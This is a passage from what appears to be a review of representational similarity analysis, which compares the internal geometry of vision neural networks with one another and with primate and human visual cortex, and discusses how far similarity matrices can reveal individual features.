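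Shared variance dropped with depth in all of these cases, but the size of the drop depended on the network and the measure. The lowest shared variance was 71 per cent in another small architecture and 62 per cent in AlexNet, where it rose again to 84 per cent in the second-to-last layer. With Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance, shared variance in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 74 per cent. With correlation distance, subtracting each unit's mean response raised the agreement slightly.

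Most of the disagreement was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the response patterns in each category and compared only the ten averages, the networks shared 88 per cent of the variance. Averages of randomly chosen images agreed significantly less, so noise reduction alone doesn't explain the result. The networks seem to have similar distances between cats and trucks, but to differ in which cats they represent as most alike. This fits the earlier finding of about ten shared directions for ten categories.

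The likely explanation is that the training task requires the network to separate the categories but doesn't specify how to arrange the members within each one. Two further results fit this explanation. Agreement in the last layer was high after the first pass through the training images, then fell as classification improved. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, raised agreement to 65 per cent when it silenced 60 per cent of the units. It made the categories more tightly clustered, which leaves less room for differences within them. At 80 per cent dropout, the arrangement of the category averages became less consistent too.

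The RDMs don't establish that the ten networks learned different features. One network might separate the cats by coat colour and another by pose, or both might encode both properties at different strengths. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) demonstrates that networks can have different similarity matrices even when their codes serve the same function equally well. For linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that RSA reliably tracks function only when constraints on the solution allow just one similarity matrix.

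Mehrer and colleagues recommend testing a group of networks, as one would with experimental subjects. Whether testing several networks changes a conclusion depends on the question. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained networks from five seeds for each of several learning rules and compared them with human fMRI. In early visual areas, the standard deviation of alignment scores across seeds was at most 0.006, while untrained and conventionally trained networks differed by 0.031 in V1. In IT, uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger than the variation between seeds.

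### Changing the objective and the data

Training data affects the later layers more than the early ones. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and found that only the early layers were similar. Untrained networks were much less similar to either, so training, and not just the shared architecture, made the early layers alike. Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data. A transformer trained on 3 per cent of their images had lower layers much like those of one trained on the full set, but the higher layers needed far more data to become similar.

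These effects need to be compared with the effect of the seed. Mehrer and colleagues trained networks on two separate sets of photographs from the same categories and found differences about as large as those from changing the seed alone. A researcher who trains one network on each data set could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the photographs.

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 pretrained models on 23 image data sets, the largest comparison of training objectives covered here. The models included supervised models (trained to predict category labels), self-supervised models (trained on images without labels), and image-text models (trained to match pictures with captions). Using one layer near the end of each model, they computed CKA for every pair of models on each data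 set. They then tested whether the pairs most alike on one data set were also the most alike on another.

Suppose three pairs of models have similarity scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on photographs of flowers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on medical scans. The scores are lower on the scans, but the correlation between the two lists is 1, so the relative similarities are perfectly consistent. Across the real data sets, this correlation averaged 0.756. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, but the correlation was highest among self-supervised models. It was lowest between image-text and supervised models.

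Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions ties a model's features to particular categories, so its geometry transfers poorly to pictures outside those categories. They didn't test this, and they offer other explanations. The layer they took from the self-supervised models may be further from those models' training task, and those tasks vary more. The effects of objective and training data are also hard to separate in their sample. Only image-text models had trained on the largest data sets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, was supervised. The evidence for an effect of the objective is therefore suggestive, but weaker than evidence from an experiment that changes only the objective.

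The models that Ciernik and colleagues compared did not cluster clearly by architecture, whereas Raghu and colleagues found large differences between transformers and ResNets. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Ciernik and colleagues compared only one layer per model and Raghu and colleagues compared all of them. Networks can have similar geometries in their late layers even when their earlier layers differ. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 study, in which the objective and the training images affected the match with human visual cortex more than architecture did.

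On data sets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar geometries. But on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, many pairs of models classified well with quite different geometries. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual cues, so models can classify them correctly in more ways. For example, a background of water might be enough to identify a boat.

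*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares two image-text encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learns only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learns to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. The researchers trained another network to reconstruct each photograph from the encoder's final output, and the reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes. This is more direct evidence about retained information than a CKA score. However, the models also differ in training data, since SigLIP was trained on only the English part of the collection. The method shows that SigLIP2 keeps more detail, but not whether it uses that detail to match images with text.

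### Shape and category at each depth

To find out which properties account for a layer's geometry, a researcher needs images in which those properties vary independently. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) used 54 photographs of objects from six categories, chosen so that each object had a close match in shape in another category. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) reused these photographs and added a set of 32 images, half showing animals and half showing other things, with bar-shaped and rounded examples of each.

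People arranged each set once by shape and once by category, which gave two model RDMs for each set. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.006) in the set of 54, but correlated at 0.48 in the set of 32 despite the design. Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship with one model after removing what the other explains. They also tested whether a simple description of each image's coarse layout could predict category across different shapes, and it scored below chance in both sets.

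They then compared every layer of four ImageNet-trained networks with the two model RDMs. Shape was usually already significant in the first layer. Category stayed near or below the significance threshold for most of each network and rose in the last few layers. The correlations in the final layer were:

| Network | Shape, 32 images | Category, 32 images | Shape, 54 images | Category, 54 images |
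|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

In the set of 32, shape still fitted the final layer better than category did in three of the four networks, but in the set of 54, category fitted better in three. Which property appears to dominate therefore depends on the set used.

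Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. The measurements support this for shape as people judged it in these pictures, but the networks could be responding to other visual properties that go with category, such as texture, which the study did not vary separately. The final layer also has one unit for each of the 1,000 labels the network learned, so some sensitivity to category is expected there. The geometry also reflected broad groups such as animals, which is more informative because most of the labels are much narrower.

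Most of the correlations are well below 0.5, so much of the geometry matches neither model. Some of the gap may come from the human judgements, since only four people rated the set of 32 and 16 rated the set of 54. The results also come from a single trained copy of each network. Given what Mehrer and colleagues found, the category correlations would probably vary less across seeds than the shape correlations, because they depend more on distances between categories than within them.

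All the pictures were greyscale, so the experiment could not test for colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues studied colour in SigLIP and SigLIP2 by swapping red and blue in photographs and looking for a matching change in the encoder's responses. They could imitate the swap by applying the same rotation or reflection to the responses at every location, and pictures reconstructed from the transformed responses changed colour accordingly. Rotations and reflections leave all distances unchanged. To the extent that one captures the swap, the original photographs and their colour-swapped versions would have the same RDM, even though the encoder responds differently to the two sets. A researcher would need to include both versions of each photograph in one set and measure the distance between them to reveal the effect of colour.

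## Do vision networks share a geometry with the visual brain?

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared monkey and human IT in 2008, none of the computer models they tried reproduced the category clusters that the two species shared. A few years later, networks trained on large collections of photographs came much closer, and researchers have since compared hundreds of them with visual cortex. Many match it moderately well, but very different networks match it about equally well. A good match is therefore weak evidence about which features a particular network has learned.

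### Thirty-seven models and 96 pictures

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 model representations with Kiani and colleagues' monkey recordings and with fMRI of human IT. They used 96 pictures of isolated objects, 92 of which the monkeys had seen. Most of the models were older designs. Some were built by hand, while others imitated the visual system and had learned from unlabelled images or a few hundred labelled ones. The new model was AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each of its layers counted as a separate representation.

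The case for RSA is strongest for problems like this one. The models ranged in size from 99 units to 2,904,000. Predicting a few hundred voxels from the largest one would have meant estimating hundreds of millions of weights, far more than 96 pictures could support. With RDMs, the researchers could test every model in the same way with one set of pictures. A mapping with enough free weights can also make a poor model look good, whereas a model's own RDM is fixed before anyone looks at the brain data, so a poor model can fail the test. But the researchers have to assume that the recorded voxels or neurons preserve the geometry of the whole population. That would hold if the recordings sampled the population's dimensions at random, which is doubtful for fMRI because neurons with similar tuning often share a voxel.

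Most of the older models' RDMs correlated significantly with the IT RDM, but none reached the noise ceiling for the human data. These models did not clearly separate animate from inanimate things, or group human faces with animal faces that looked very different. AlexNet's match to human IT improved through its layers, and its last two hidden layers came close to the ceiling without reaching it. Even in those layers, the category clusters were weaker than in either species.

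Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then tried to close the gap. They trained three linear classifiers on AlexNet's last hidden layer, using separate pictures, to detect animate things, faces and bodies. They combined the classifiers' outputs with the network's layers and weighted all of them to match human IT. On pictures left out of the fitting, this combination explained the human data as well as the noise allowed. The same procedure did not work with the older models' features. AlexNet therefore contained information that the older models lacked, in a form that a weighted sum could extract. But the researchers chose those three divisions because they already knew that IT emphasises them, so the result doesn't show that AlexNet learned IT's geometry by itself.

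Similarities found with 96 isolated objects could also be coincidental. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) generated 1,960 images from 49 three-dimensional objects in seven categories, varying each object's size, position and viewpoint and pasting it onto a random background. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques, averaging 47 presentations of each image. They mainly tested how easily one could read an object's category from the responses, after matching the networks to the recordings in number of units and amount of noise. Models of V1 and V2 performed near chance, and HMAX, an older model of the visual pathway, did only slightly better, while the best deep networks performed as well as IT.

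The models that did well on this test also had RDMs more like IT's and predicted the responses of individual sites better. Because the backgrounds were random, the similarity can't be explained by the monkeys and networks both using the background to recognise objects, such as a car by the road behind it. Cadieu and colleagues noted that equal performance leaves open whether the networks and the brain compute the categories in the same way.

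### Do the layers follow the order of the visual areas?

If a network processes images as the brain does, its early layers should resemble early stages of vision, and its later layers should resemble later stages. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tested this in space and time in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*. They showed 15 people 118 photographs of objects in natural settings. They used fMRI to locate brain activity and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to track it by the millisecond. They then computed an RDM for each millisecond of the MEG data, each small patch of cortex in the fMRI data, and each layer of an eight-layer network trained on 683 categories of object.

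In space, the early layers matched only regions at the back of the brain, and the later layers matched regions further forward. In time, the researchers found the moment at which each layer best matched the MEG data, then correlated that moment with the layer's number. They repeated this for four control networks with the same architecture:

| Training | Correlation between layer number and time of best match |
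|---|---|
| objects | 0.35 |
| scenes | 0.44 |
| photographs with random labels | −0.01 |
| noise images | −0.04 |
| none | −0.60 |

The RDMs of all five networks correlated significantly with brain activity, including those of the untrained network, which matched V1 better than the object-trained network did. A significant correlation can therefore come from the architecture alone. The order of the layers is better evidence of a shared geometry because it appeared only after training on real categories, but the effect is modest, and the order was weakly reversed within the first four layers.

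The spatial order has also proved fragile. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks with fMRI from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures. On average, the layer that best matched IT was 56 per cent of the way through the network and the layer that best matched V1 was at 59 per cent, with no significant difference between them. The expected order emerged only when the researchers weighted the features in each layer to fit each region, which put the best layers at 48 per cent for V1 and 70 per cent for IT.

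### Shapes that no network had seen

All these studies used pictures of objects, like those the networks were trained on. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead used 64 abstract silhouettes. A quarter were regular figures with at least one axis of symmetry. The rest were irregular, and were simple with curved edges, simple with straight edges, or complex. An earlier team had recorded the responses of 119 monkey IT neurons to these shapes and found that neither pixel differences nor HMAX could account for the responses.

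Kalfas and colleagues compared the neurons with AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The rank correlation between RDMs peaked at about 0.6 in the deep convolutional layers, just below the limit set by the reliability of the neural data. In untrained copies, it was about 0.4. The early layers matched equally well with and without training. The architecture therefore accounts for a good part of the match. Training on photographs improved the match even though the test shapes were quite unlike anything in the training set, which is hard to explain if the networks had learned only shortcuts specific to those photographs.

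A random tenth of the active units in AlexNet's best layer (315 units) could match the neurons as well as the full layer did. In VGG-19, about 100 units were enough. This suggests that the score reflects something spread across the layer rather than confined to a few special units. It also means that researchers can't use the score to find the units responsible.

In each network, the final two layers matched the neurons poorly, no better than the first layer did. Yet these last layers best matched how people sorted the same shapes by similarity. Both the people and the last layers were especially sensitive to whether an irregular shape had straight or curved edges, more so than the neurons. A network's geometry can therefore match neurons at one depth and human judgements at another.

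### Why do so many networks fit equally well?

Storrs and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the researcher adjusts the network before comparing it. A network might have "the right features in the wrong proportions", such as plenty of units for colour and only a few for shape. As an illustration, suppose a brain region encodes shape and colour equally strongly, and two networks encode the same features unequally. For round and long objects in red and green, the squared distances might be:

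| The two pictures differ in | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape only | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| colour only | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| shape and colour | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Without fitting, each network's RDM correlates at 0.69 with the brain's, but the two networks' RDMs are nearly uncorrelated with each other (−0.04). If the researcher can rescale the shape and colour parts separately, both networks fit the brain perfectly. An unfitted comparison tests both the features and their proportions. Fitting reduces this to a test of whether the features are available, which no longer distinguishes these two networks.

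To fit real networks to human data, Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to 100 components, the directions along which its responses varied most across 3,020 other photographs. They computed an RDM for each component and combined these RDMs using non-negative weights, chosen to match the human RDM as closely as possible. They then combined the layers in the same way. They always tested the result on people and pictures left out of the fitting.

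The nine networks had between 25 and 825 processing steps. When only the layers were weighted, untrained networks explained on average 12 per cent of the variance that any model could have explained in human IT. Training the networks or fitting the components alone raised this to about 20 per cent, and doing both raised it to 48 per cent. Training seems to produce many of the features that matter in IT, but in proportions that differ from the brain's.

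Eight of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people differ from one another before the components were free to vary, and none did afterwards. Neither depth nor accuracy at classifying photographs predicted how well a network matched IT. With different weights, the same nine networks could also fit V1 well, even though V1 and IT have quite different geometries. One person's IT RDM correlated at 0.38 with the group's average IT RDM, while a person's V1 RDM correlated with that average at only 0.16. Because a network can fit either region when its components are weighted differently, a good fit to one region doesn't show that the network itself has that region's geometry.

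*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) found much the same on a larger scale. Its preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, describes 224 models and a large fMRI data set. When other factors were the same, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well. There was also little difference between networks trained on images alone and those trained to match images with text. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference. These results undercut the 2014 conclusion that a network needs category labels to resemble IT. AlexNet differed from the models it was compared with in depth and number of training photographs as well as in its labels, and the 2014 study could not separate the effects of these differences.

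One possible explanation for the equal scores is that the networks have learned the same things. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks share. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. If this explanation is right, the features that distinguish one network from another contribute very little to its score, so a high score isn't evidence that the brain shares an unusual feature found in that network.

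The other interpretation is that the tests are too lenient. Conwell and colleagues lean towards this view because their models' representations clearly differed even when their scores did not. They suggest that the usual methods of linking models to brains "may be too flexible". Researchers can check this by generating artificial data from a known model and seeing whether the analysis identifies that model. Unfitted RSA did well when Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from a known layer of AlexNet. For fitted comparisons with human behaviour, *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the best-fitting model need not be the one that generated the data.

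Both readings are probably partly right. Networks trained on natural photographs can be expected to learn some of the same features, and fitting then removes many of the remaining differences. On either reading, the evidence supports claims about a broad class of networks better than claims about one network's features. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) stays within this limit. Its networks, trained only to predict fMRI responses, did so about as well as the best object-recognition networks, but the paper uses their predictions only to check that the training worked. It uses other methods to find out what the voxels respond to.

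A stricter standard would not solve the problem, because several network designs can meet it at once, particularly when the data are noisy and there are few pictures. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than brains differ from one another. In Storrs and colleagues' study, three of the nine fitted networks already predicted people's IT geometry about as well as other people's brains did.

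Unfitted comparisons can still separate models that represent different hypotheses. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained one copy further towards a bias for animals and another towards a bias for objects. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, which includes much of human IT, the animal-biased network's RDM correlated at 0.18 with those of 16 people, compared with 0.11 for the object-biased network and 0.08 for the original. Further back, the two biased networks did not differ significantly. The correlations are low, but the comparison is informative because the networks shared a starting point and the researchers had predicted the result from earlier brain data.

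### Where the geometries part

Networks that match the brain on ordinary photographs can fail to match it on other pictures. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI. The networks fully captured the geometry of real objects in lower visual areas but not in higher ones, and they did not fully capture the geometry of artificial objects in either. Changing the architecture or training, or adding recurrent connections, made no real difference. This result is less favourable than the one with abstract silhouettes, though the networks fell short of the ceiling there too.

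Adversarial images are a harsher test because they are made to fool a network. In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) made two kinds from 40 photographs. The first kind looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet assigned each image to the original photograph's category with over 99 per cent confidence. The second kind looked like the original photograph with slight noise, but AlexNet put it in the wrong category. The researchers compared the network's layers with fMRI data from three people, one of whom was an author.

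In the visual areas examined, the slightly altered photographs evoked patterns similar to those of the originals, in line with what people see. This is not very surprising, since those pictures are also similar pixel by pixel. The result for AlexNet is more surprising. If its geometry followed its classifications, the noise images should have come to resemble the originals somewhere in its later layers, but they did so only at the output. For these pictures, the geometry of every intermediate layer matched neither the network's own classifications nor human vision. An RSA study of only the 40 ordinary photographs could not have detected this mismatch.

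Recurrent processing in the brain is another source of mismatch, since most of these networks pass signals only forwards. In the masking experiment by Xie and colleagues, AlexNet's eighth layer, the output layer, best matched the lateral occipital complex when recurrence was intact, but the fourth layer matched best when an early mask disrupted it. The second layer best matched early visual cortex in both conditions. In the EEG data, the differences were largest between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A second network, ResNet50, showed the same main pattern.

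Xie and colleagues used AlexNet to measure the complexity of features, assuming that deeper layers encode more complex ones. They did not offer it as a model of recurrence. The measure is rough, because the confidence interval for the best layer with the early mask ran from the fourth to the eighth, and in other studies the final layers matched IT poorly. As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, the geometry also can't show whether recurrence adds new features or strengthens existing ones. The same ambiguity between features and their proportions makes unfitted networks hard to interpret.

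### Training a network towards the brain

Researchers can also train a network to resemble the brain and see what else changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks whose second-to-last layer had been guided during training by human brain activity, with a different visual area used for each network. Guidance from later areas made the networks harder to fool with adversarial images. Shuffling the brain responses across images did not give the same benefit, so the benefit depended on information about particular images.

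A simple explanation would be that these networks had learned to rely on the same level of detail as people, who recognise objects mainly from a middle band of spatial frequencies (here 28 to 56 cycles per image). Across the guided and control networks, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on this band and at 0.87 with reliance on the coarsest detail.

Shao and colleagues then tested the explanation directly by training new networks. They scrambled the information outside a chosen band in 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, which biased the networks towards that band. Favouring the middle band did not make the networks more robust and sometimes made them less robust. Favouring coarse detail made them only slightly more robust, even though it shifted their reliance towards it much further than brain guidance had. With either bias, the networks' geometry became at most slightly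 more similar to that of human visual cortex.

Despite the near-perfect correlation, reliance on certain spatial frequencies seems to accompany a brain-like geometry without producing it. The link that Toosi and colleagues found between spatial frequency and category coding in IT may therefore not be causal. Experiments that change one feature and then measure the geometry again are still uncommon in this literature, and this one suggests that comparisons between existing networks can easily mislead.

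### Do networks judge similarity as people do?

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and replies in text, so a researcher can ask it how similar two pictures are. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked several such models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. They used non-metric MDS to place the rocks in eight dimensions, the number an earlier study had chosen for human ratings, and then rotated and rescaled each model's map to line up with the human dimensions.

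GPT-4o's correlation with the human dimension was 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red versus green hue. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 0.75 for hue, while ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier whose distances came from its internal responses, scored about 0.01. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose to 0.80, because the model's ratings contained hue information that was mostly missing from the smaller map.

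Comparing one dimension at a time can reveal agreement that a single RSA score misses. If a model and a person use the same dimensions in different proportions, their RDMs may correlate poorly. However, the researchers rotate and stretch the model's map to fit the human one, so the high correlations show that the human dimensions are present in the map, but not that they are the model's own axes.

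Sanders and colleagues also used the maps to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. They used a standard model of categorisation, which assigns an item to a category by its similarity to remembered examples. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's choices better than a map from human ratings did. The researchers suggest that the AI models capture a cleaner version of human perception. Noise in the human ratings may explain much of the advantage, since most pairs of rocks had only one or two ratings. The AI models also gave their ratings in answer to a question, and a model that has learned from human writing could give human-like answers without having the same geometry in its visual layers.

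## Can individual features be recovered from the similarity matrix?

Sanders and colleagues could find lightness and grain size in the models' maps because they had human dimensions to rotate those maps towards. Researchers who study an unfamiliar layer usually have no such target. They can't recover the layer's features from the RDM alone, because it doesn't determine how any single unit responds. They can derive candidate features by adding assumptions, but different assumptions can produce different features from the same RDM.

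### Four images and two sets of axes

Suppose a layer has two units. One responds to shape, giving 1 for round things and −1 for long ones. The other responds to colour, giving 1 for red and −1 for green. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces a second layer whose units each respond to a mix of shape and colour.

| Image | Shape unit | Colour unit | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
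| red, round | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| red, long | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| green, round | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| green, long | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each rotated unit responds to a combination of shape and colour. The first, for example, responds most to the red round image and least to the green long one. But in both layers, the squared distance is 4 between images that differ in one property and 8 between images that differ in both. The two RDMs are therefore identical, and any RSA score is the same whichever one is used.

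The same holds for any number of units. If X is the table of responses, with a row for each image, a rotation multiplies it by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity. The table of dot products is then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, the same as before the rotation. A rotation of r units has r(r − 1)/2 independent angles, which is 1 for two units and 4,950 for 100 units.

The matrix also can't show whether a feature depends on one unit or on thousands. Four units that each respond with 0.5 to round things and −0.5 to long ones add 4 × 1² = 4 to the squared distance between a round thing and a long one, the same as the single shape unit.

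Correlation distance is a partial exception. Kaniuth and Hebart (2021), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, write the correlation as a dot product between patterns that have each been standardised across units. Standardising removes any difference along the direction in which all the units rise together. In the first layer, the red round image evokes (1, 1), which doesn't vary across units and so has no defined correlation with any pattern. In the second layer, the same image evokes (1.41, 0), which correlates perfectly with the green round image's (0, −1.41).

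A rotation can therefore change correlation distances greatly in a small layer. These distances still don't reveal the units' tuning, because any rotation that preserves the direction of the overall average leaves the correlations unchanged. With 100 units, such rotations have 4,851 independent angles. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average, so no rotation affects it.

### What the geometry does fix

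Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe the relationship between tuning and geometry as one-way. The distances between stimuli can be calculated from every unit's responses, but they are not enough to recover each unit's tuning, because that tuning is a projection of the stimulus points onto one axis, and many sets of axes are compatible with the same points.

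The distances can rule out some kinds of tuning. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulate populations that encode the orientation of an edge, with each unit preferring a different angle. With narrow tuning, two edges 30 degrees apart may activate entirely different units, so their response patterns are as far apart as those for two edges at right angles. With wide tuning, the distance keeps growing with the angle, and the response patterns form something close to a circle. A researcher who finds that distances level off at 30 degrees can therefore reject evenly spaced, widely tuned units. But the result doesn't establish that the units are narrowly tuned, because Kriegeskorte and Wei shift and rotate some of their simulated codes and get tuning curves that look nothing like the originals but have the same RDM.

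Two sets of tuning curves with the same Euclidean geometry can differ only by shifts, rotations and reflections. The similarity matrix therefore contains everything about the mean responses except the position of the cloud of points they form and the choice of axes. Recovering features from it requires a reason to prefer one set of axes.

### A readout can undo a rotation

One response is that the axes don't matter. A later stage that computes a weighted sum can read shape from the first toy layer with weights of 1 and 0, and weights of 0.71 and −0.71 give the same output from the rotated layer. In general, if w is the list of weights for the original units, the weights Qᵀw give the same output from the rotated ones, since XQQᵀw = Xw. The new weights have the same sum of squares, so the rotated layer doesn't need a stronger readout.

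Kriegeskorte and Wei extend this argument to an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the responses. After a rotation, the observer needs a new readout but makes the same errors. This again assumes evenly spread noise. Real neurons are often noisier when they fire more, and Kriegeskorte and Wei say the best way to handle such noise is unresolved.

The argument correctly describes what information is available, but most artificial networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately after computing weighted sums. This is commonly a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. In the first toy layer, a ReLU produces (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so all four images remain distinct. In the rotated layer, it produces (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The green round and green long images become identical, so no later layer can separate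 them. Two layers with the same RDM can therefore have different RDMs after a ReLU.

Khosla and Williams (2023) suggest in *Soft Matching Distance* that because ReLUs act on individual units, they may make training favour some axes over others. This is their answer to a common justification for CKA and similar measures, that the next layer's weights can be changed to undo any rotation. The justification holds for rotations made after the ReLU, but many of these would give some units negative responses, which a ReLU layer cannot produce.

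### Do networks settle on the same axes?

Khosla and Williams first show that rotation-invariant measures can miss the loss of individual features. Many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer, each a small patch of weights, visibly detect edges. When Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation that mixed the filters together, almost no edge detectors remained. CKA, a rotation-invariant measure, treats the two sets of filters as equivalent because rotating the filters only rotates the layer's responses before the ReLU.

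They then developed a measure, soft matching, that detects the difference. If two networks have the same number of units, it pairs their units one-to-one to maximize the average correlation between partners. If the numbers differ, a unit can divide its weight among several partners, but every unit within a network has the same total weight. This prevents a large network from matching everything. In one of their examples, a six-unit network contains all the units of two three-unit networks that have nothing in common. Both small networks would match the large one perfectly if every unit could choose its best partner, but soft matching gives each a score of 0.5.

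Khosla and Williams's main experiment tested whether trained networks share axes or only a geometry. They took two networks and gradually rotated the axes of one from its original units to a random set of directions. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so a measure based on them would stay constant, but the soft-matching score fell steadily. This happened in both early and late layers, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16), or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The networks' individual units were therefore more alike than a shared geometry alone would produce. Khosla and Williams describe the axes as similar but not identical. Most hidden units, they note, have no recognisable meaning, so a shared axis need not correspond to a feature with a name.

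They also compared four object-recognition networks with human fMRI. A fitted linear mapping ranked all the networks and visual pathways similarly. Soft matching favoured convolutional networks over transformers in the ventral pathway, which includes IT. Both kinds of network matched that pathway better than the others. Soft matching is the stricter measure, and it can clearly separate models that looser measures can't. But its fMRI results are harder to interpret as evidence about neurons, because a voxel's tuning also depends on which neurons happen to be neighbours.

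Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to several brain systems. They report that the axes are consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, and that these axes allow fewer neurons to be active and reduce the wiring needed downstream.

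*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks contain units selective for particular classes, although they have no information about why those classes matter to people. The importance of faces or food to people may therefore not be needed to explain why some neurons are selective for them. The paper proposes that structural constraints such as nonlinear activation functions make some axes more useful than others.

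Some individual axes are also easy to interpret. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* used regression on a trained network's features to predict the responses of recording channels in human brains. In the left fusiform gyrus, 47 channels (about 41 per cent) responded along a consistent axis through the network's feature space. One channel in the fusiform gyrus followed a gradient from natural to artificial objects, and one in the inferior temporal gyrus followed animacy. But this analysis relied on each channel's own responses, which an RDM discards.

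### Reweighting units that are already known

A researcher who has a network's responses can keep its units as the axes and compare the resulting similarity matrix with another system's. Ordinary RSA weights all units equally, whereas feature-reweighted RSA gives each unit i its own weight βᵢ. The similarity of two images with standardised response patterns x and y is then Σβᵢxᵢyᵢ/p, where p is the number of units. Kaniuth and Hebart fit the weights to a target matrix by regression, with a penalty on large weights, and test them on data not used for fitting.

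Kaniuth and Hebart used AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with four sets of 84 to 118 object images. The targets came from fMRI, MEG and people's arrangements of the images by similarity. Reweighting the networks' features markedly improved the match to these targets and affected which network matched best. Reweighting fMRI voxels to match a network or behaviour improved the match even more, probably because some voxels carry more signal than others. Some fitted scores exceeded the usual noise ceiling, which assumes unadjusted weights, so they propose a different way of calculating it.

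The toy layers show why the choice of axes matters for reweighting. Suppose the target system encodes only colour. With plain dot products, each layer's similarities correlate at 0.5 with the target's across the six pairs. In the first layer, setting the shape unit's weight to zero raises the correlation to 1. In the rotated layer, no weighting of the two units raises it above 0.5, because each unit mixes shape with colour. Unlike ordinary RSA, reweighting is therefore sensitive to how individual units encode features.

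However, the weights are a poor guide to which units matter. The first AlexNet layer in the study has 290,400 units, but 118 images give only 6,903 pairs, so a vast number of weightings fit equally well. The penalty selects one with small weights, which tends to spread the weight across units with similar responses. The method also requires a target matrix, so it can show that a layer contains what is needed to reproduce another system's geometry, but it doesn't discover the layer's own features.

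### Learning features from odd-one-out choices

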